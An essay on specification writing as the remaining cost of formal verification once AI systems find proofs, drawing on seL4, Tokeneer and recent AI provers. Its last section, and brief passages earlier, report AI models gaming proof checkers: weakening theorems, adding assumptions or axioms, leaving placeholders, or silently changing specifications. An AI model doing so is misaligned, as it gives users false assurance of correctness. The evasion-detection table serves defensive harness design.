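# Specification Writing as the Remaining Cost of Formal Verification When AI Finds the Proofs

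## Specifications, proofs and what a proof checker does not check

Formal verification means proving that a program or circuit meets its specification, a written statement of what it must do, with a machine checking the proof. A test runs the program on some chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) traces the idea to the 1960s and to computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. For decades, verification took so much expert labour that it was used on only a few kinds of software, including operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. AI systems now do a good part of that labour. In June 2026, the project that develops the Lean proof language presented a case in which a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library,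 into Lean and proved the result correct on its own (Lean, 2026).

The value of such a proof depends on the statement proved. A sorting function, which is much smaller than zlib, is enough to show how.

### A contract for sorting

Suppose someone wants a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns it sorted. The usual specification for a function is a contract with a precondition, which callers must ensure, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. Any list is valid input here, so the precondition can be empty. A natural first attempt at the postcondition is "the output is in order", meaning that no element is larger than the one after it.

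A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets the contract, because the empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. Any proof checker will accept the proof, which is very short. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives another example, a loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which meets the same contract.

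The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, and this too is easy to get slightly wrong. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on proving quicksort correct, first requires only that the same numbers occur in both lists. As the tutorial points out, a sort could then turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Counting repairs the clause:

```
for every list xs:
    sort(xs) is in order, and
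    each number occurs in sort(xs) exactly as often as in xs
```

This is essentially the definition of a correct sort in Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*. For whole numbers, it allows only one output for each input list. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction on the length of the list. Two ordered rearrangements of the same list must both begin with its smallest element, and the same argument then applies to the remaining elements.

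When records are sorted by one field, the contract allows two records with equal keys to come out in either order. Requiring a "stable" sort, which keeps ties in their original order, takes an additional clause. The contract also sets no limit on running time. A program that tries one rearrangement after another until it finds an ordered one satisfies both clauses, though it may have to try more than 10^18 rearrangements to sort twenty different numbers.

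The empty list also satisfies some specifications outside the classroom. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it because the contract does not require common elements to appear in the result. Tan found the same problem while training a model with a verifier's verdict as the reward. One task's only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model learned to return 0.

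### Four products, and what checks each

A finished verification project contains four things.

| Product | For an insertion sort | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement specification | The output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input | People, who compare it with what they want; tests can supply evidence |
| Code | The sorting program | The verifier or proof checker, against the requirement specification |
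| Auxiliary annotations | "Inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered" | The verifier or proof checker, which rejects a wrong one |
| Proof | The steps that lead from the definitions to the contract | The proof checker |

People use "specification" for both the first row and the third, which is confusing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, define a specification as a triple of precondition, postcondition and auxiliary elements such as loop invariants (properties that hold at every pass of a loop). The precondition and postcondition are part of the requirement, while the auxiliary elements exist only to make the proof succeed.

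In Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)*, the contract is easy to tell apart from a statement needed only for the proof. The contract has two lines, one requiring the output to be sorted and the other requiring it to be a rearrangement of the input. Insertion sort lifts one element out of the array, shifts the larger ones to the right and drops the lifted element into the gap. Partway through the shifting, the array holds one value twice and lacks the lifted one, so it is not a rearrangement of the input. The proof therefore needs a statement that the array would be a rearrangement if the lifted value were put back at the current position. Callers of the sorting function have no reason to read this statement. If Filliâtre had got it wrong, he would have noticed because the proof would have failed. But the proof would have gone through, with less work, if he had left the rearrangement line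 out of the contract.

Only the requirement specification has to be trusted, because a mistake in it can produce a valid proof of the wrong thing, whereas a mistake in an auxiliary annotation only wastes time.

The checker tests an annotation only if the user states it as something to prove. Most tools also let the user assume a statement without proof, and anything can be proved from a false assumption, so Tan had to filter out programs containing the Dafny line `assume false`. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) use assumptions deliberately. They verify repairs to large code bases and summarise the untouched functions with axioms, which they then have to test separately. The user has to trust any unproved assumption, just as they have to trust the requirement.

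The other complication is that the same contract can be an auxiliary annotation or a requirement specification, depending on who uses the function. The quicksort in the F* tutorial relies on a helper that splits a list in two around a pivot. The first contract for this helper requires only that the lengths of the two parts add up to the length of the original list. That is enough to prove that quicksort terminates, but it doesn't specify which elements belong in which part. For users of the sort, the contract is an auxiliary annotation. If a library offered the helper to other programmers, the same contract would be a poor requirement specification.

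The requirement also includes every definition it rests on. "In order" needs a definition, and the Princeton chapter gives three, one by adjacent elements and two by positions in the list. It recommends proving two of them equivalent, since a mistake in one would probably break the equivalence. Such a proof builds confidence but can't show that the definitions are right, because they have to match an idea in somebody's head. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A statement's name doesn't guarantee its meaning either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can name a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it without having proved the Riemann hypothesis.

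### Two families of tool

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user or an AI system writes out the proof, usually as a series of tactics, which are commands that each carry the argument a step further. The system assembles a complete proof object from these tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lean's reference manual describes a kernel that does nothing except check such objects. The kernel's small size matters because the kernel is the part that must not be wrong, and because a small design lets other people write their own. Independent kernels for Lean exist in Rust and in Lean itself, alongside the original in C++. Proofs written this way are long. In the Lean course text *Specifications in Practice*, insertion sort takes six lines of code, and the lemmas that prove it correct take over fifty.

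Annotation-based verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and VCC (for C), check code that has contracts and auxiliary annotations written into it. The tool computes logical formulas that together imply the code meets its contract, then passes them to a solver such as Z3, which tries to prove them automatically. If the solver succeeds, nobody sees a proof. If it fails, the user adds an invariant or an intermediate assertion and tries again. Ma and colleagues, who used tools of both families, found the solver faster but had no recourse when it ran out of time. The user also has to trust more software. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, notes that provers often run to hundreds of thousands of lines and inevitably contain bugs, and that most such systems answer only yes or no, without producing a proof that a simpler program could check.

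Small kernels reduce this worry but don't remove it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking a bogus proof of the theorem as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The checker is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. The trusted base also includes the requirement specification and the assumptions about hardware and surrounding software.

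### Sound, complete and faithful

A requirement specification can be wrong in several ways, and Ma and colleagues have useful names for them. A specification is *sound* if the intended behaviour satisfies it. Replacing "in order" with "strictly increasing" in the sorting contract makes it unsound, because no rearrangement of [2, 2] is strictly increasing and every correct sort therefore fails on that input. A specification is *complete* if no wrong implementation satisfies it. "The output is in order" is sound but far from complete, since a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

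Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the request allows and S the set that the specification allows. Soundness means R ⊆ S, and completeness means S ⊆ R. The two-clause contract is sound and complete, so S = R.

Preconditions can also be too strong. If a sorting contract requires the input list to be already sorted, a program that returns its input unchanged will verify. A milder case is the sorting contract in *Loop invariants* (2012), which requires a non-empty array for convenience, so a proof against it does not cover empty arrays.

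A specification is *faithful* if it covers all the behaviour that the request concerns. Suppose the request is to sort a page of search results by price and to keep that order when the user exports them. Someone writes the two-clause contract for the sorting function and verifies the function against it. The contract is sound and complete for that function, but the export can still scramble the list because nobody specified that it must keep the order.

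Papers use these terms differently. Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" as above. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *VerusEval* (2026) reverse the two meanings, so a "sound" specification admits no wrong output. Wang and colleagues call a specification "faithful" if it matches the requirement exactly, which makes it both sound and complete.

An unsound specification is also easier to notice than an incomplete one. If the specification is unsound, correct code fails to verify and somebody looks for the reason, though the search may be long because a specification bug is only one of seven possible causes of a failed proof that Bugrara lists. If the specification is incomplete, no proof fails because of it, so nothing prompts a search. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that verification in Dafny establishes that the program's behaviour lies within what the specification allows,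 but not how much else the specification allows. Checking completeness means ruling out every wrong program, including those nobody has written. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good specification should make a buggy program *fail*, so when a program may contain bugs, a successful verification may mean that the specification is too weak.

One of the main theorems proved in the zlib conversion is that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing what the program has compressed returns the original data. This theorem is incomplete on its own because a "compressor" that changes nothing would satisfy it, but the project also proved properties of the compression format itself. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked the code in April 2026. The agent, which did not know that the program had been verified, ran it more than 105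 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two bugs elsewhere, which more work on the existing proofs would not have revealed. A crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes could crash the part that reads archives, for which the project had no theorems. That is a failure of faithfulness, at least for anyone who took "verified" to cover the whole library. The other bug was in the trusted base. It was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

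The strictest procedure in Lean's manual for validating a proof rebuilds it in isolation and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Even then, the manual lists human error in that trusted statement among the remaining risks.

Proof search, in the strict sense, is finding a proof that the checker accepts for a statement somebody has already fixed. If a machine did all of this, someone would still have to write the requirement specification and review it against what people want. In many tools, someone would also have to find the auxiliary annotations. Agarwal and colleagues, like many others, expect the bottleneck to move to the specification. Whether it does depends on how much work each of these tasks took to begin with, and on how much of each AI can also take over.

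## How verification work was divided, and what remains if proofs cost nothing

The most detailed account of the human effort behind verification comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs). A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, proved in Isabelle that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Klein et al. (2009) report that the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and they break down the effort by task.

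### The seL4 accounts

The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each system call does but leaves many choices open. For instance, its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures, so its scheduler searches a set of queues in order of priority. The team generated this specification automatically from a Haskell prototype. The third level is the C code. The proof first shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract specification allows, then shows the same for the C code and the executable specification.

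| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, with design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
| Setting up the translation to the executable specification | 3 person-months |
| C code | 2 person-months |
| Proof, abstract to executable specification | 8 person-years |
| Proof, executable specification to C | just under 3 person-years |
| General proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 person-years |

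The abstract specification is the requirement specification here because it is the one people have to compare with what they want from a kernel. It took four months, and the two proofs took 33 times as long, not counting the tools.

Much of the proof time went into auxiliary annotations such as invariants. Klein attributes 80% of the first proof, or about 6.4 person-years, to establishing invariants, and the team proved more than 150 of them. One is that a thread must be waiting for a reply if anyone holds the right to reply to it. Establishing an invariant includes both thinking of it and proving that every kernel operation preserves it, and the team did not time the two separately. Members of the UCLA Secure Unix project in the late 1970s also found that invariants dominated the proof work. After five person-years, they had finished 90% of their specification but only 20% of their proofs.

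The seL4 team also had to do more proof work whenever the kernel changed. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and up to a week to verify. Adding a faster way to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

Few projects separated specification from proof this clearly. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, had about 35,000 lines of Coq. The compiler itself made up 13% of those lines, and specifications and proofs together made up the other 87%. A combined figure like this shows that verification took a lot of work, but not how that work was divided between specification and proof.

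### How proofs grow with the statement

Proof effort also depended heavily on the size of the statement being proved. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle developments. They found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, which they measured by counting the distinct definitions in it. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) had already found that effort grew in proportion to proof length in nine projects associated with the seL4 verification. Together, the two results imply that a statement twice the size took about four times the work.

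Klein (2017) reviews this research and gives several reasons for caution. People often state a lemma in more detail than it needs, and in most cases the fit is much weaker unless the researchers leave out definitions that the proof never uses. The coefficients vary widely between projects. Other researchers examined the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of Isabelle developments, and found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software verification was well represented among the 50. The measurements concern single lemmas, and nobody has shown that whole specifications behave the same way.

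As a rough model, suppose a specification of size *s* takes effort *a·s* to write and *b·s²* to prove. The ratio of proof effort to writing effort is *(b/a)·s*, which grows with *s*, so the largest specifications would benefit most if proofs took no effort. The model also gives one reason why people kept specifications small. Each further clause added more proof work than the one before, which made it tempting to leave clauses out. People would no longer have that reason if proofs took little effort.

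### Tokeneer, the Beacon Chain and experts on the clock

The balance was very different in a project where a solver did the proving. Tokeneer controls entry to a secure area by checking a person's token and fingerprint. Altran Praxis built its entry station for the US National Security Agency, which wanted to show that formal methods were affordable. The specification is a 117-page document in Z, a notation based on set theory. The company spent 233.5 hours writing it and arguing informally that it had the right properties, according to *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020).

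Cristiá and Rossi then translated the specification into the language of {log}, a solver for formulas about sets. The solver proved 523 statements in about 14 minutes, including four of the five security properties the company had formalised. The researchers estimate that they worked 40 to 120 hours, presumably mostly on translating the specification and setting up the statements. So the specification took two to six times as long as all the work needed to prove its properties automatically. These hours exclude the separate work of verifying the final program.

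*Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain* (Cassez, Fuller and Asgaonkar, 2021) reports spending 16 person-months on the component of Ethereum that keeps track of its validators, the participants who stake money and vote on new blocks. About six went into translating the Python reference implementation into Dafny and proving that it had no runtime errors, such as overflows. About ten went into writing functional specifications and proving that the code met them. Both figures combine specification and proof, so we can't tell from them how much time proof automation would have saved.

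*What's in a Proof?* (Jain, Barke and colleagues, 2025) has finer timings. The study logged every edit and verifier call while eight experts at Microsoft Research worked on small tasks such as binary search. Six of the eight were designers or maintainers of the language they were using. The four who used Verus received correct code and had to specify and prove it. They spent around 60% of their time on the proof, which here means loop invariants and other annotations apart from the contract. Specification took up most of the first quarter of a session and about 10% of each later quarter.

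The other four experts used F*, where programmers often write specification and proof into the same types. Jain and colleagues therefore counted the two together, at 55–65% of the time. Both groups worked on textbook problems with a clear description and test cases, so they had little to work out about what the code should do. Working that out could take far longer in a real project.

### What Baumann and colleagues meant by specification

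People had called specification the bottleneck long before AI provers existed. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012) used the solver-based verifier VCC to verify core parts of PikeOS, a commercial microkernel used in aircraft and elsewhere. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification: Specification is the New Bottleneck*, they concluded that "not verification but specification is the real bottleneck" for large systems.

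They divide the work into three phases. In the first, the only one that produces a requirement specification, the engineer turns informal documents into formal statements. The PikeOS documents were incomplete. For example, the kernel's reference manual describes a system call that sets a thread's priority and returns the old one. It does not mention that another thread can interrupt the call and change the priority in the meantime, so the value returned may not be the one the caller expects. Somebody has to notice this and decide what the call should guarantee. Reading the code can help, but Baumann and colleagues warn that the engineer may then copy the code's mistakes into the specification.

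In the second phase, the engineer writes contracts for the functions inside the kernel, loop invariants, and data structure invariants. VCC checks each function separately and relies only on the contracts of the functions it calls, so even a small helper needs one. Each contract must be strong enough to support the proofs of its callers and weak enough to be provable itself. PikeOS made this harder because its functions are short but many work on the same large data structures, so the engineer had to consider several contracts at once.

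The third phase is verifying each function against its contract, mostly by adding annotations until the solver succeeds. VCC needed a hint to prove that there is an integer equal to 1. The order of the assertions and the order of the loop invariants both mattered. For part of the memory manager, the team wrote five lines of annotation for every line of code.

Of the nine issues Baumann and colleagues list, only the gaps in the documentation are mainly about what the kernel should do. Most of the others concern its internal contracts and invariants. When discussing the second phase, they describe the bottleneck more precisely as finding "the right auxiliary specifications and specifications of interfaces between modules". Most of these specifications are auxiliary annotations, so users of the kernel don't have to trust them.

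The PikeOS project therefore shows what happens when a solver does the last step but people still write the annotations. It is weak evidence that requirement specifications took the most effort. VCC also had no separate syntax for requirement specifications, which made them hard to tell apart from the other annotations. Baumann and colleagues wanted separate syntax, partly because anyone certifying a system has to know which statements are the proved requirements.

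### Kleppmann's argument

In the modern argument, the requirement specification itself will be the hard part. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses the seL4 figures to calculate that each line of C needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He argues that bugs in most software cost less than such proofs, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway, so companies had little reason to verify their software.

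Kleppmann expects AI to change this because proofs suit language models unusually well. A model can make up nonsense without doing harm, since the checker rejects the bad proof and the model tries again. Companies also have a new reason to want proofs, because people can't carefully review all the code that AI writes. When he wrote this in December 2025, a specialist still had to guide the process, and he expected full automation within a few years. The zlib conversion followed about six months later.

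The challenge then is to get the specification right, which means knowing whether the proved properties "are actually the properties that you cared about". He still sees a benefit, because although writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought, he considers it "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". He also expects AI to help by translating between formal and natural language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable. The seL4 accounts support his comparison, since the specification took four months and the proof took eleven years. The Tokeneer hours don't contradict it, because people did not write those proofs by hand.

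Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* makes a broader version of this argument, in which the limit is human oversight in general. The company reports verifying software 350 times faster than people do by hand. It argues that human work still grows in proportion to the amount of code if somebody has to understand every codebase and write a specification for it. It proposes writing one generator that produces all the specifications for a task, so that people need to check only the generator, and only once. This is attractive when one rule covers every case, such as that a translated program must behave like the original, but a kernel and a payroll system have no such rule in common.

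### The arithmetic

How much a project gains from cheap proofs depends on the share of the work that proofs took before. Call the total effort 1 and the share that goes into proof *p*. If proof becomes *k* times cheaper, the remaining effort is (1−*p*) + *p*/*k*, and the whole project becomes

```
1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)
```

times cheaper. Computer architects know this formula as Amdahl's law. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/(1−*p*), so even free proofs can't make the project cheaper than its other parts.

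The value of *p* from the seL4 figures depends on what one counts as the project. In the table, the two seL4 proofs count as 11 person-years, or 132 months, and one value of *k* is the 350 from Theorem Labs.

| What counts as the project | Proof (months) | Other work (months) | *p* | Gain, *k* = 10 | Gain, *k* = 350 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification and seL4 proofs | 132 | 4 | 97% | 7.9 | 31 | 34 |
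| The same, plus prototype, translation and C code | 132 | 33 | 80% | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| The same, plus general proof tools | 240 | 33 | 88% | 4.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

The first row fits Kleppmann's argument best. If proofs took no work, verifying an existing kernel would take four months instead of more than eleven years. All of that time would go to specification, which would take no longer than before. If the kernel still had to be designed and programmed, as in the second row, specification would be about an eighth of the remaining work and the Haskell prototype nearly three quarters. AI also writes code, which would raise specification's share again.

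The result depends even more on whether the invariants count as work for people or for the machine. If a machine did all the other proof work but people still had to establish the invariants of the first proof, 6.4 of the eleven years would remain, and the gain in the first row would be at most 1.7 instead of 34. This figure is pessimistic, since part of the 6.4 years went into proving invariants that the team had already found. Even so, it gives an estimate for the situation that Baumann and colleagues described, in which the solver worked well but the annotations still took most of the effort.

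Projects with a smaller *p* gain less. The Verus experts spent about 60% of their time on proof, so they could have worked at most 2.5 times faster. For Tokeneer, if all of Cristiá and Rossi's hours count as proof, the limit is between 1.2 and 1.5 times. None of these figures includes much time for reviewing the specification. Klein gives no separate number for review, and a team that relies on machine-written proofs might want to spend more time on it than the seL4 team did.

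### Specification errors that failed proofs exposed

The formula is right only if reducing proof effort leaves the other work unchanged. In the seL4 project, the proof and the other work were linked. The first proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input and assumptions that were too strong. The team made the rest to simplify the proof.

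The work on the C code led to another 78 changes in the two specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier and 34 added implementation limits that users should know about, such as the largest possible identifier for an address space. The slides for *Verifying an Operating System Kernel* (2007) give an interim count of 90 patches to the abstract specification and 22 to the Haskell kernel.

So the specification that the team finally proved differed from the one it had developed in four months. The accounts don't show how long the corrections took, and much of that time was probably recorded as proof work. Suppose the corrections took a tenth of the proof effort, or about 13 months, and people would still have to make them if proofs took no effort. The limit in the first row then drops from 34 to about 8. Even a small share of the proof time lowers the limit this much because so little other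 work is left.

Other projects had the same experience. Jain and colleagues saw experts revise the specification when a proof got stuck, sometimes to fix an error and sometimes to make the proof simpler. They also cite a month-long study of Coq users in which more than 75% of proof attempts required a change to the initial definitions or specifications.

An automated prover can expose such errors too. Tokeneer's most important security property concerns when the door may unlock. The company's formula covers a single step of the system, but the intended property is about sequences of steps, which Z can't express. The company acknowledged this in its documentation. To get closer to the intended property, Cristiá and Rossi tried to prove lemmas stating that the system can reach the critical state only by certain routes. Many of these lemmas were false because the shutdown operation could interfere.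 They became true once the researchers assumed that the system was not waiting to start an administrator's operation. The researchers did not find this assumption in the documentation, and suggest that the company may have thought it too obvious to write down.

In the Beacon Chain project, the error was in the document that programmers used as their reference. One function looks up the votes of a committee of validators in an array of fixed length, so Dafny required a proof that no committee is larger than the array. While attempting this proof, Cassez and colleagues found that with more than 4,194,304 active validators, some inputs make the function read past the end of the array. The network had about 250,000 validators at the time, so no test under realistic conditions would have triggered the bug. Dafny's solver could identify the unproved condition, but people needed many hours to work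 out when and why it failed.

If an automated proof attempt produces a counterexample, it shows where the code and the specification disagree, and somebody can then decide which is wrong. If the prover runs out of time, the statement may be false or merely difficult to prove, so Baumann and colleagues recommend running a bounded model checker alongside VCC. The model checker unrolls loops a limited number of times and replaces function calls with the functions' code instead of relying on their contracts, so it needs no auxiliary annotations. When it finds a violation, it shows the steps that lead to it. It can't prove the program correct, because an error may lie beyond the limit. Similarly, an AI prover that failed to prove a statement could try to prove its negation.

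These reports are useful only if they reach a person. In Kleppmann's description, the checker rejects a proof and the AI tries again, so a failed attempt need not be recorded. Jain and colleagues built an F* agent in which one language model plans the specifications, helper functions and lemmas, and a second turns the plan into F* code. The models then revise the code or the plan in response to the verifier's errors. The agent solved the two tasks they tried, after seven and eight rounds. But the plan includes the specification, so the agent can respond to a failed proof by changing what it has to prove. The experts also did this, partly for convenience like the seL4 team, but they knew that they had changed the specification. Someone who receives only the finished, verified program from an agent won't know whether the specification changed, unless the agent has to leave the requirement specification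 alone or ask before changing it.

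## Proof search: what AI provers now do without people

AI agents can now write proofs with almost no human help. In most of the systems described here, somebody fixes the statement first and the agent may write only the proof, but the agent that Jain and colleagues built could also change the specification it was supposed to prove.

### How a coding agent proves a lemma

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, describe a system called Aria. It combines Claude Code, a general coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.7, with a harness, which is a program that starts the agent, limits what it may do and checks its output. Aria proves a lemma in Rocq as follows:

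1. The harness gives the agent the lemma's name. The agent opens the source file and reads the statement, the definitions it uses and the lemmas before it. Often it looks for a similar lemma and adapts that proof.
2. The agent writes a complete proof into the file.
3. The harness runs Rocq on the file step by step. If a step fails, the harness returns the line, the error message and the goal that was still open at that point. A step that runs for more than 300 seconds also counts as a failure.
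4. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to thirty times. All attempts belong to one conversation, so the agent still has its earlier errors in view.

The open goal is the most useful part of the feedback. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own Rocq agent. The agent had a hypothesis that every array element before position *i* fits in 32 bits, and had to prove the same for the element at a position *j* with *j* ≤ *i*. It applied the hypothesis directly, and Rocq returned the open goal *j* < *i*, which showed that the agent had overlooked the case *j* = *i*. The agent went back, split the proof into two cases, and found that another hypothesis covered *j* = *i*. An older agent had found the same two cases but used up its budget on *j* = *i* because it didn't identify that hypothesis as the fact it needed.

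As Kleppmann noted, a wrong attempt does no harm. Rocq's kernel rejects it, and the only loss is the time spent on it.

### How much they prove

To test Aria, Kan and colleagues removed the proofs from existing projects and left the statements, definitions and imports in place. The agent had no access to the network or to the version history, so it could not look up the originals. The main target was Iris, a Rocq framework for proofs about concurrent programs that share memory. Experts can need hours or days for a single Iris lemma. Aria proved every lemma in all four collections:

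| Collection | Lemmas proved | Proved on first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four core modules of Iris | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust standard libraries, verified with Iris | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Parts of Iris not yet converted to Lean | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The run on the Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma, without human intervention. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. The Rust lemmas are closer to ordinary software verification than the Iris core, much of which is about the logic itself. They concern types such as `Arc` and `Mutex`, which threads use to share data safely.

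Earlier systems proved much less. In 2019, ASTactic proved 12.2% of 13,137 theorems from open-source Rocq projects. In 2024, COPRA proved 48.3% of 118 theorems from the CompCert compiler. Many of these systems searched for a proof one tactic at a time, and others repaired the model's proofs with a fixed procedure. The percentages come from different collections of theorems, but reglang allows a direct comparison. Rango, a 2025 system, proved about one in eight of reglang's theorems.

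Better models seem to explain more of the recent progress than better harnesses do. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own Rocq agent on 100 theorems from real projects. It succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with GPT-5.4 but only 36.7% with the weaker Qwen3.5-Flash. With a third model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, removing the agent's two special kinds of feedback lowered its success rate only from 90.9% to 86.8%. Claude Code reached 85.7% with that model, so RAIN's main advantage was its lower price, about 1.4 cents per theorem instead of 2.8. But older fixed procedures did hold models back. With the same model, PALM, a system from 2024, solved 61 of 93 theorems in up to 40 tries, while RAIN solved 84 in one.

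The models may also have seen some of these proofs in training, since Iris has been public for years. Kan and colleagues found that Aria's proofs differed from the originals except where the proof was a trivial single line. The 72 Lean lemmas had no Lean proofs to copy, but proofs of their Rocq counterparts are public. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested RAIN on 100 theorems from a project first uploaded a month after the release of the model they used, and it succeeded in 93.3% of attempts.

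Proof search remains unsolved in some areas. Afonso and colleagues chose 280 hard statements, 200 from C programs and 80 from Linux kernel code, and their agent proved 60% of them, compared with 47% for the best earlier system. The 60% is hard to judge because nobody knows how many of the 200 statements from C programs are true. Aria's results on the Iris core and the other Rocq collections don't have this problem, because every lemma there already had a proof.

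### Refutations and harder statements

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a prover built mostly at Amazon Web Services. Because a new statement may be false, EasyProver looks for a proof of either the statement or its negation. It uses Anthropic's Fable-5 model without further training. An agent can start other agents to try different approaches or prove helper lemmas, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents.

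EasyProver settles nearly every problem in the established benchmarks. It solved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. It proved 588 and refuted nine of the 600 verification conditions in NTP4VC, which are formulas that a verifier derives from annotated code. It settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, where the usual task is to prove that a short program meets its specification.

Ganguly and colleagues do not break down the VERINA total into proofs and refutations, but they list an earlier result from the company Harmonic. Its system settled 183 tasks and proved 160 of them, so it refuted 23, or about one in eight. Each refutation means that the program and the specification disagree. These disagreements could easily go unnoticed because VERINA's designers supplied proofs for only 46 tasks, according to *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga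 and Li, 2026).

Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder set of tasks, AEGIS. One agent wrote Rust solutions to problems from the programming site LeetCode, and the tool Aeneas translated them into Lean. Another agent then wrote statements about the translated programs. The translation keeps details that a mathematical description of an algorithm leaves out, such as the possibility that an addition overflows or an array access fails, and the proof has to rule out both.

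In a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each, EasyProver proved 1,054, left 943 unresolved, and did not attempt the other three. It refuted none, but the researchers had already excluded statements meant to be false and those for which a testing tool had found a counterexample. Some of the 943 may still be false. More time would probably help, since one Iris lemma took Aria 4.7 hours.

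The success rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases but only 31.0% for explicit contracts, which many verification projects need to prove. Even weak statements about ordinary code could require long proofs. For one program, which sorts the numbers at even positions upwards and those at odd positions downwards, the Lean file with its proof has 336 lines. The theorem is only that the function returns successfully and that the output is as long as the input. EasyProver failed to prove a still weaker statement about a 66-line merge sort, that the function returns without an error for lists of up to 50,000 numbers. Proving that the output is sorted would require further work on top of this.

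### How an agent can evade the task

An agent that can edit the whole file can make the checker accept it without proving the original theorem. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.6 model to repair twelve broken Isabelle proofs, three times under each of five procedures, for a total of 180 runs. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but in six of these the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. In one of the six, it made the proof trivial by adding the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions.

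All six cases were among the 69 results that Isabelle accepted under the two procedures that let the model edit the whole file and try up to four times. A third procedure also allowed four tries but let the model return only the body of the proof, so the model could not change the theorem. This procedure produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, only slightly fewer than the 31 and 32 from the other two.

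A harness has to block several such evasions:

| Evasion | How a harness can detect it |
|---|---|
| Leaving a placeholder in the proof, such as `sorry` in Lean or `Admitted` in Rocq | Search the file for placeholder commands; in Lean, also list the axioms behind the theorem, where `sorry` shows up |
| Adding an axiom from which the goal follows | Compare the project's axioms with the original ones, or allow only a short list |
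| Weakening the theorem or adding an assumption | Compare the statement with a copy saved beforehand |
| Deleting the lemma | Check that every target lemma is still in the file |
| Changing a definition or import | Require all text outside the proof to stay identical |
| Using Lean's programming features to register a result that the kernel never checked | Recheck everything from scratch with a separate tool |

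Aria's harness blocks edits that introduce placeholders, axioms or new imports, and checks after each turn that no target lemma has disappeared or changed. Zhou and colleagues check for placeholders, new axioms and altered statements once their agent stops. EasyProver freezes the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, then runs a separate Lean tool called Comparator on the finished proof. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs. The service allows three standard axioms and compares each theorem with a separate file of statements. To save time, it does not recheck everything from scratch, so it does not defend against the last evasion in the table.

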